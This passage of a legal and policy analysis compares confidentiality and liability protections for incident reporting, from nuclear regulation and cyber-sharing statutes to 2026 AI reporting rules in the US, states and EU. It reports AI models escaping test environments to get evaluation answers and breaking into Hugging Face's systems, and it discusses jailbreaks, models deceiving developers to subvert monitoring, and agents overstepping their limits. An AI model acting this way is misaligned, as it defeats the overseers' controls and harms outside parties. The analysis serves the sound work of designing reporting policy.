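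The instruction to use only the minimum restrictions has done little to limit them. In 2008 the NRC found that its new rules met that standard. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) called the current computer and telephone restrictions "very restrictive" and out of line with the status of SGI as unclassified information. It proposed to let people view SGI on networked computers, provided that the documents stay on a protected central system, and to allow commercial voice encryption that meets a federal standard without separate NRC approval. It said the existing limits are a particular burden for companies designing new reactors with security built in from the start. Some of this reflects better computer security since 2008, but the agency itself decided what the minimum was, and it took nearly 18 years to propose a lower one.

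### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realized their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there had received no clear warning about Davis-Besse and made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar failure to pass on a near miss had preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514.

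A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and to share what it learned from operating plants. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose reports were later at issue in *Critical Mass*. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of its members are experienced staff on loan from other plants, so they know what a well-run control room looks like and how people make a plant look better for an inspection. They spend roughly two weeks watching the work and interviewing staff. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses its findings with the company's chief executive, but does not publish the score or the report.

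INPO has no power to fine anybody or shut a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it used embarrassment instead. At a yearly meeting of chief executives, INPO's president would show every plant's scores by name. Executives found criticism harder to ignore in front of the whole industry than in a private report. The pressure also worked because, as the book's title suggests, an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The utilities also mostly served separate territories and, unlike AI developers, rarely competed for the same customers, so they lost little by helping a weak member improve.

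A bad score costs a company money as well as embarrassment, even though the public never hears of it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities, insures plants against property damage and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

### How much the private channel owes to the regulator

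The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private pressure. INPO had criticized its management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The following January, INPO's president sent the utility's leadership an unusually harsh letter calling the situation an embarrassment to the industry, and the utility's two top executives soon left. It is hard to know whether the letter would have worked on its own, because by then the plant had been idle for nine months and the utility needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

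The NRC and INPO have an agreement on how they work together. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but the agency generally avoids keeping copies, which keeps them out of the files that people can request under FOIA. The NRC also accepts INPO's accreditation of a plant's training programs as meeting its own training rule, but it still does its own inspections and makes its own findings. Unlike with a voluntary submission, the regulator can check that the private process is working without taking possession of everything it produces.

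Around 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had their own reason to prevent shutdowns, which lose them a great deal of money. As with aviation, no comparable group of plants went without the private program, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

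Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while both organizations were visiting the plant. Outsiders who wanted to know how INPO had judged the plant before the discovery had no right to see its reports.

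### Compulsory notices that the public can read

Plants must report certain events to the NRC even if they also share them through the private channel. Under 10 CFR 50.72, a plant must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on how serious the event is. It must report an emergency declaration within one hour. For many events, 10 CFR 50.73 also requires a written report within 60 days that explains the cause and what the plant is doing to prevent a repeat. Both the telephone notices and the written reports name the plant. The NRC posts most of the notices on its website within a few days and puts the written reports in its public document library.

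Reports of what went wrong at nuclear plants have therefore been public for decades, while the industry's assessments of plant management have stayed private. If a pump fails, anyone can read the event report, but an INPO team's view that the maintenance department is complacent stays with the company and its peers. This division seems reasonable, because the NRC can check the facts in an event report, while the criticism depends on staff being willing to speak freely. However, it keeps the plant's neighbors from learning about the complacency, which might matter more to them than the pump failure.

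Security events have separate notice rules, with deadlines as short as 15 minutes for an actual or expected attack. Any public version of a notice must omit SGI, including weaknesses the plant has not yet fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 to drop the written follow-up reports for the most and least urgent of these notices, reasoning that its inspectors would document the events anyway.

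The same proposal would abolish a dedicated notice for cyber events, including those that could have affected a plant's safety or security systems but did not. No plant had ever used this notice. Companies had instead reported incidents through the ordinary safety and security notices, and the NRC now wants to make that the rule.

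## Cyber threat and incident laws: liability protection, compulsory reports and expiry dates

A nuclear plant reports cyberattacks to the NRC, but most American companies have no single regulator that collects such reports. Congress has passed two laws that direct the information to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that volunteer technical details of threats. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires some companies to report serious incidents and protects those reports. Congress designed the 2015 Act for speed, so companies can share information without the express statement or validation that PCII requires.

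### What companies can share under the 2015 Act

The 2015 Act covers two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system, such as suspicious probing of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, or the actual or potential harm from an incident. A defensive measure is generally an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The Act excludes measures that damage other people's systems.

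Suppose an intruder gets into the water utility's network through a flaw in its pump controls. The utility can share the flaw, the intruder's code and the setting that blocks the attack. A memo about which manager ignored earlier warnings would probably fall outside the Act, because nobody needs it to identify the threat.

Before sharing an indicator, the utility must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. For example, it must remove a customer's billing record but can keep the email address that sent a malicious attachment. CISA, the DHS agency that receives the indicators, runs its own automated check for personal data and sends possible cases to human reviewers.

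The utility can share indicators with other companies or with the government. To be protected from lawsuits over sharing with the government, it must generally use DHS's channel, which accepts email, web forms and automated feeds. The main exceptions are follow-up conversations about an indicator it has already shared and discussions of a threat with its own federal regulator. An AI developer that emailed its findings only to another agency could lose this protection, though most of the other protections would still apply.

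The Act protects sharing in five ways:

- **Liability.** Courts must dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving indicators under the Act, or for monitoring its own network.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange indicators and help each other respond to threats without breaking antitrust law.
- **Public release.** Indicators given to the government are exempt from FOIA under Exemption 3, and from state records laws.
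- **Privilege.** Sharing does not waive trade secret protection or any other privilege the company already has.
- **Regulatory use.** Federal and state agencies may not use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement case over them, although they can use them to inform new cybersecurity rules.

The liability protection stops a customer from suing the utility for telling the government about the intrusion, but not for leaving the flaw open. The Act creates no new evidentiary privilege, so the customer's lawyers can still ask for the utility's own records. The limit on regulators covers only "lawful" activities, so a regulator could argue that it does not apply if the utility broke a security rule.

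The antitrust exemption might be unusually useful to AI developers, because they compete directly and their models often share weaknesses. One developer could warn its rivals about a new attack without first checking whether this could look like collusion.

### Which AI hazards count as cyber threats

The case of the developer whose model can attack water plants would fit the 2015 Act well. Each flaw the model found is a security vulnerability, and the attack code is a method of exploiting it. The broader finding that the model can carry out such attacks is less certain to qualify. The developer could call it an attribute of a threat, but a water utility can repair its pumps without knowing how the developer trained the model.

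A weakness in the defenses around model weights would also qualify. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are harder to classify. Some defeat a security control, such as a prompt that makes an AI agent hand over a company's private files. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen may be more dangerous, but a report about it would probably fall outside the Act because the jailbreak does not harm a computer system.

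The Act is hardest to apply to a model that acts without instruction. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), OpenAI said that in July 2026 its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its information. This definition does not clearly require a human attacker, but a court might have to decide whether software can make an "effort".

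Hugging Face would have little trouble reporting the intrusion under this definition, since its systems were equally exposed no matter who or what was responsible. OpenAI could probably share the flaws its models used and how they got past the controls. But the Act may not cover an explanation of why the models left the test environment, such as what their training had rewarded, because a network defender can block the attack without it. Other developers would probably want that explanation most, as it could help them prevent the same behavior in their own models. A model that lied to its evaluators but accessed no system without permission would be even harder to describe as a cyber threat.

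Companies were slow to disclose such events in 2026 even though the Act was in force. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that OpenAI and other firms revealed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months afterward, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. These delays suggest that developers need some other reason to come forward, though they do not prove that the Act failed, because the companies may have told the government earlier.

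### Participation fell while the protection stayed the same

CISA opened an automated feed for indicators in 2016, called Automated Indicator Sharing. The DHS Office of Inspector General published these figures for it:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
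| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of shared indicators fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022. CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators and then stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

The recovery in 2024 also depended mostly on one participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably sent mostly the same ones to both collections and the yearly total counted them twice. Without this platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

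Participation is a better measure of whether companies wanted to use the feed. It fell by 65 percent from 2020 to 2024. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason, because the legal protections did not change during those years and federal agencies, which have much less to fear from a lawsuit over sharing, left at almost the same rate as other participants. The number of federal agencies fell from 52 to 18, and the number of other participants from 252 to 87.

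The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by CISA, which had not finished a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. CISA officials said that participants struggled to identify the indicators relevant to their industry, and that many commercial security products did not fully support the feed's data format. They also said that some agencies lacked the staff to prepare information for others, or preferred to share it only within the government. PCII also had practical problems in its early years.

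The protections may still be useful, because the table leaves out any indicators that companies share by email or through industry groups. *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, a law firm's note, reports that several agencies' inspectors general reviewed sharing under the Act and judged it adequate overall. CISA officials expected the volume of indicators to fall if the Act expired, which suggests that they think the protections matter to at least some companies. Ten of the 135 participants that the DHS inspector general approached answered its questions. All ten were private and found the feed useful, but participants who valued the feed may have been more likely to reply.

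Some companies may therefore need protection from lawsuits, but it did not keep the others involved. An AI reporting system would also have to give developers something useful in return, such as timely warnings about problems in similar models.

### Lapses and short extensions

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and did not renew it in time, so it lapsed on October 1 as a government shutdown began. The spending law that ended the shutdown on November 12 revived the Act until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days, until another spending law extended it to the end of September. Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2, 2026, moved the date to December 11, as EconoTimes reported. On December 8, renewal was still uncertain.

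In 2025 Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the Act, also resisted a simple renewal for a reason separate from whether the Act worked: he wanted new limits on CISA's involvement with online speech. An expiry date prompts Congress to review a law, but it also gives individual members leverage to demand something else in return for renewing it.

If the Act lapses, it still applies to anything companies did under it before the expiry date, and to the information the government obtained that way. For example, if a developer reports a flaw on December 10 and the Act expires the next day, the report remains exempt from FOIA and the limits on regulatory use still apply.

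A second report on December 12 would not have the same protection. The developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 or, if the report qualified, on PCII, which has no expiry date. The developer would also lose the antitrust exemption for new exchanges with competitors. Congress could later revive the Act and cover the gap retroactively, but the developer could not count on that when deciding whether to report.

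Repeated lapses are a particular problem for automated sharing, because a company has to decide whether to turn off a continuous feed. In September 2025, as the Act first approached expiry, the DHS Office of Inspector General found that CISA's senior leaders had not approved a plan for the agency's feed, which cost about $1 million a month to run. CISA replied that it had no immediate plans to close the feed, even if the Act expired.

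### Compulsory reports under the 2022 Act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect, and CISA must use that rule to define which companies and incidents the Act covers. GAO (2024) counted 59 requirements the Act placed on DHS, including a proposed rule and a pilot program on ransomware.

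CISA published the proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to more than 300,000 organizations. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. The proposal would require reports from information technology companies that knowingly provide software or services to the federal government, among others. Many leading AI developers provide such services, so the rule could apply to them even if the president never designates AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

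Some protections for these reports are stronger than those in the 2015 Act. A court may not admit a report as evidence, and a plaintiff may not obtain it in discovery, even from the company. The same applies to drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare the report. Comair wanted this kind of privilege for its pilots' reports. The privilege does not cover network logs, emails or an investigation the company would have carried out anyway, so people harmed by a breach can still find out what happened.

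The 2022 Act also exempts reports from FOIA and bars lawsuits based solely on submitting one. Federal and state agencies may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate or punish that company, unless the agency lets companies meet its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena. CISA can share the subpoenaed information with regulators and prosecutors, who can use it against the company, so companies that report on time keep more protection.

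Voluntary reports of other cyber incidents receive the same protections. However, the Act covers only incidents that actually jeopardize a computer system or its information, not those that were about to. If a developer stopped a model just before it escaped its test environment, a report of the event would probably fall outside the Act, although other developers could learn as much from it as from a successful escape.

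### Should a compulsory report get protection?

One objection to protecting compulsory reports is that companies need no reward for filing what the law already requires, so protection takes evidence away from regulators and injured people without benefiting the public. The judges in *Critical Mass* reasoned similarly that publicity could not stop companies from supplying information the government required.

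The objection holds only if a legal duty produces a full and honest report. CISA needs to know how an intruder got in and which other companies might be vulnerable, often before the victim has finished investigating. If plaintiffs could use the victim's early guesses against it, its lawyers would have good reason to remove anything from the report that the rule did not strictly require. The FAA made a related point when defending its voluntary programs.

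Another argument for protecting reports is that regulators find it hard to enforce a reporting duty when only the company knows about the incident. A company that expects punishment for reporting might decide that it is unlikely to be caught and say nothing. Protection gives the company less to fear from reporting, and the threat of a subpoena makes it riskier to stay silent.

The case for protecting a report is strongest when the underlying facts remain available. The 2022 Act does this better than the PCII rule, under which a company may be able to argue that its original documents are protected too. The Act's limit on enforcement is harder to justify. If a company reports that it ignored a known danger for months, a regulator may have to prove this from other sources, which may not exist for many AI hazards. A better compromise might be to limit penalties for companies that promptly report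 and repair a hazard, as the FAA does for airlines, and let regulators use the report to order the repair.

### The White House proposals of late 2026

In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI developers report security incidents. By November its AI task force was also discussing how to make reporting less risky. The first accounts differed on which companies would benefit.

The task force met on November 12 and, according to Constantin, who relays Reuters' reporting, covered two separate subjects. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and a vice chair of the task force, gave an update on planned national standards for how AI developers tell others about safety incidents and cybersecurity problems. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes adds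 that Reuters described possible approaches, not a rule or a new legal protection.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, instead reports that the task force had advised agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily reported critical incidents. The 12-month period matches what the White House announced in December, but the accounts based on Reuters linked the legal relief to infrastructure operators.

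On December 7, the White House issued a presidential memorandum directing agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take any lawful and necessary steps to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that agencies should spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information, including about incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report.

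The memorandum appears to cover both AI developers and infrastructure operators. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's account in Korean, refers to individuals and companies that find a vulnerability or incident and voluntarily report it to help with recovery and prevention. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, described the memorandum as a message to owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors" (*White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*, The News International, 2026). A developer could therefore ask for relief when it reports an intrusion or a software flaw. But because the memorandum concerns cybersecurity, it offers little to a developer whose model can help someone make a pathogen.

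### What a memorandum cannot promise

The memorandum, which news reports called a "safe harbor", asks agencies to find ways within their existing powers to excuse companies from penalties. It does not itself excuse any company. An agency could, for example, announce that it will not fine companies that report promptly and fix the problem. It could also promise in writing to keep reports confidential, which would strengthen a company's claim under Exemption 4.

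| | 2015 Act | 2022 Act | December 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Volunteered threat indicators and defensive measures | Required reports of incidents and ransom payments, and voluntary reports of cyber incidents | Volunteered information about cyber vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Public release | Exempt from FOIA | Exempt from FOIA | No new exemption |
| Regulators | May not use indicators against lawful activities | May not punish a company using only its report, with exceptions | Each agency decides what relief it can offer |
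| Private lawsuits | No claims over the sharing itself | No claims over the submission, and no use of the report in court | No protection |
| How long it lasts | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | No expiry date | A 12-month effort, which a president can end |

The president can direct federal agencies but cannot take away a private person's right to sue. If a developer reports that its model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital can still claim damages and ask for the developer's records. States can also enforce their own laws, and a state attorney general does not have to follow a federal agency's leniency policy. Only Congress can override those state laws nationwide or create a new FOIA exemption.

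A later administration could withdraw the memorandum and any informal policies that agencies adopt under it. The government has five years to seek many federal civil penalties, so a company that promptly reports a 2027 incident might still face a case in 2031, under a president who takes office in January 2029. A company that relied on a written promise could argue that punishing it would be unfair, but courts rarely hold the government to informal assurances. An agency could offer more security by signing a settlement with the company or issuing a formal regulation, which a later administration could repeal only through a public process.

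## What protects AI developers who report today

No single federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new abilities in their models, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). General business laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These laws are meant to inform investors and consumers, so they make facts public and do not protect the company that reports them.

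Several newer arrangements apply to AI developers specifically.

| Arrangement | What developers provide | Compulsory? | Exposures it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department testing agreements | Access to unreleased models | No | Possibly public release and leaks, depending on the agreement |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Reports of incidents involving their models | The White House says so, but has named no penalty | None |
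| Federal incident practices, October 2026 | Reports of incidents and near misses in which an AI agent oversteps its limits | No | None by statute |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of a narrow class of serious incidents, and summaries of some risk assessments | Yes | Public release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of the same class of incidents | From the start of 2027 | Public release, at least in part |
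| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models | Yes | Public release and leaks, within limits |

None of the laws in the table stops a regulator from using a report against the company that sent it, or keeps the company's own records out of a lawsuit.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's AI center tests models before their release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it access to their models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safety guardrails so that it could look for national security risks. If the developer in the water-plant example had such an agreement, the government might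 discover the model's ability to attack the plants before the company reported it.

A written promise of secrecy in one of these agreements would help under Exemption 4, because it would be the assurance of privacy discussed in *Argus Leader*. It would help less with the center's own test results, which might fall outside the exemption, as the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid tests did.

A cooperative research and development agreement would mostly solve this problem. A federal statute bars a government laboratory from disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company supplies under such an agreement. The laboratory can also withhold comparable information that the joint work produces, for up to five years. Congress did not write the statute for AI, and it would not cover a testing agreement in some other form. It also does not protect the company from a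 regulator or a plaintiff who asks for the company's own test results.

The center may not be a very secure partner. SecureWorld reports that the center lacks permanent legal standing, and that White House officials forced out a new director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A developer in Anthropic's position might worry less about a fine than about losing government business, which a limit on enforcement would not prevent.

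### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

On October 9, 2026, the White House AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. *Exclusive: Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the requirement. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

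The task force's leaders then warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the leaders put Emil Michael in charge of building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Their first formal meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. They did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

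Reports described as an obligation may still be voluntary in law. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that carmakers had answered a federal agency's questions about airbags voluntarily, because the agency had no legal power to enforce its request. The court looked at the agency's actual authority, not at what the parties believed. By that reasoning, a developer that answers the task force's demand is probably doing so voluntarily, unless a statute supports the demand. That could help a company that also wants PCII status, which is available only for voluntary submissions.

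The demand gives developers nothing in return. It cannot create a statutory bar on disclosure, and neither can the December memorandum or the June 2026 executive order that led to a group for sharing vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed an accord with the White House that committed them to several layers of controls and audits. The president called it "morally binding", which suggests that neither side could enforce it in court.

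A separate White House framework for releasing new models shows how hard it may be for a company to prove what the government promised. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that officials presented the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let people scan or photograph it, so some companies were relying on memory. Lawyers would hesitate to approve a candid report without a copy of the government's promises. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, and one source said its definition of a covered model amounted to telling the industry "you know what I mean".

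### What the October practices define

A week after the demand, NIST (the Commerce Department's standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, systems that can act on their own. Their paper, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), gives the clearest federal definitions so far of what developers might report.

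A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies do not treat an agent's actions as uninstructed if it breaks its limits because an attacker fed it malicious instructions.

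These definitions avoid the cyber laws' uncertainty about attacks with no human attacker. A cybersecurity incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA explain, targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident is one whose source is an AI system. One event can be both, but an agent could make a payment or operate machinery without permission even if no break-in is involved.

The definitions therefore include events that existing reporting protections mostly leave out. PCII, the 2015 Act and the December 2026 safe harbor memorandum all focus on infrastructure or cybersecurity. A developer that reports an unauthorized payment by its agent could follow the federal practices exactly and still have only Exemption 4 to keep the report from the public, and that exemption would apply only if a court considers the information commercial.

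Following the practices also creates records that could later be used against the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, lists tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of the root cause and an after-action report. He points out that a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Most of these records would fall outside the 2022 Act's privilege, because the company would not create them solely for a report to CISA. The practices also encourage companies to share information publicly, which helps other developers but could weaken a later claim under Exemption 4's customary-treatment test.

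The government is still deciding how such reporting should work. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among many parties from formal notice to a designated authority. The two need different protection, because companies that exchange warnings with competitors need antitrust protection, while a company that formally reports its own failure has more reason to worry about regulators. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed two areas for future work, incident information sharing and how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users.

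### State laws with narrow thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 set a 72-hour limit but do not take effect until the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

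All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. Most of the definition requires actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must report an event without such harm only if all of the following are true:

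- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.
- The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A near miss that involved no deception would not qualify. Neither would the water-plant finding, because it describes a capability rather than an incident. But SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The finding might appear in one of those summaries, though in less detail and probably later than a water utility would want.

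SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the summaries from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. FOIA governs any copy that a federal agency receives. California's records law also does not limit discovery between the parties to a lawsuit, so the exemption does not protect the developer's own files.

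The law does not restrict how officials may use a report in enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, including for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer reports an incident and admits that it had switched off monitoring promised in its framework, the report would be good evidence against it. Not reporting would also be a violation if the incident met the definition of a reportable incident, but that definition is unclear enough that a company could often argue that it had no duty to report.

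In New York, a developer can at least rely on the state's general records law, which lets an agency withhold business information if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. This resembles the federal test that *Argus Leader* replaced. Information about a safety failure may not meet it, because release might embarrass the company without injuring its competitive position.

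The state reports also contain little. Arnold and Llerena write that the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and that some restrict what a state may do with information about companies' internal use of models. They think this information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency in Illinois while the federal government handles national security. FAA inspectors had a similar problem when they could not see national trends in airline data. Limits on sharing lower the risk of leaks, but the states may have granted too much secrecy in exchange for so little information.

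### Incident duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

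The EU also has a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. The code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
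| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends further reports every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. This is sensible because the company can report an incident before it finishes investigating. The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches also covers more than the Act's own definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include such breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

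Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain, and to have adequate security for it. They can still exchange information and issue warnings. People in the EU can also request the Commission's documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in release.

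Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a chance for the United States to learn about incidents that its own laws would miss. But an American agency could promise only as much secrecy as FOIA allows, so weak protection in the United States could limit what European officials are willing to share.

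The article does not stop the AI Office from using a company's report to investigate or fine it. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. The models had apparently left their test environment to get the answers to the evaluation.

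Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the definition the states share. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply. The public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI. The evaluation was meant to bring out hacking ability, but not an attack on a real company. A materially increased risk of mass injury or enormous property damage would be the hardest part to show. By the end of November, no AI breakout had clearly met the states' threshold, according to Fischer and Presta.

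Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is somewhat circular. Officials may need a detailed account to know whether a model deceived its developer or how much risk the event revealed, but the developer must report only events that already meet the definition. A company that is unsure can decide that an event doesn't qualify, and nobody else will have the facts to dispute that.

OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They consider it unclear whether the Act required a report at all. The EU's reporting duty may have brought a regulator information that the state laws did not, partly because the Commission reads "serious incident" broadly. The investigation also shows that a promise of confidentiality does not protect a company from enforcement.

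A company's lawyers might take this as a reason to report less. But the AI Office apparently opened the investigation because it wanted more information than OpenAI had supplied. A regulator that could not ask further questions would have to accept whatever account a company gave it. If OpenAI is fined for facts it volunteered, the case will be a much stronger argument for a use restriction.

The narrow thresholds left OpenAI to decide which details of the breach to give. The breach itself still became public, because Hugging Face had its own reasons to announce it, and OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. In late July, Arnold and Llerena still wanted to know how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether it had secured the test environment properly, which are also the facts most likely to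 help a plaintiff.

It is uncertain how much legal risk OpenAI faced. Someone hacked by a company's AI agent could sue the company for negligence without showing that anyone meant to attack them, and Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly allowed the misconduct. Fischer and Presta's claim that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone is therefore too broad as a statement about liability. They base it on the main federal computer crime law, which requires intentional access.

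### Anthropic's false police tip

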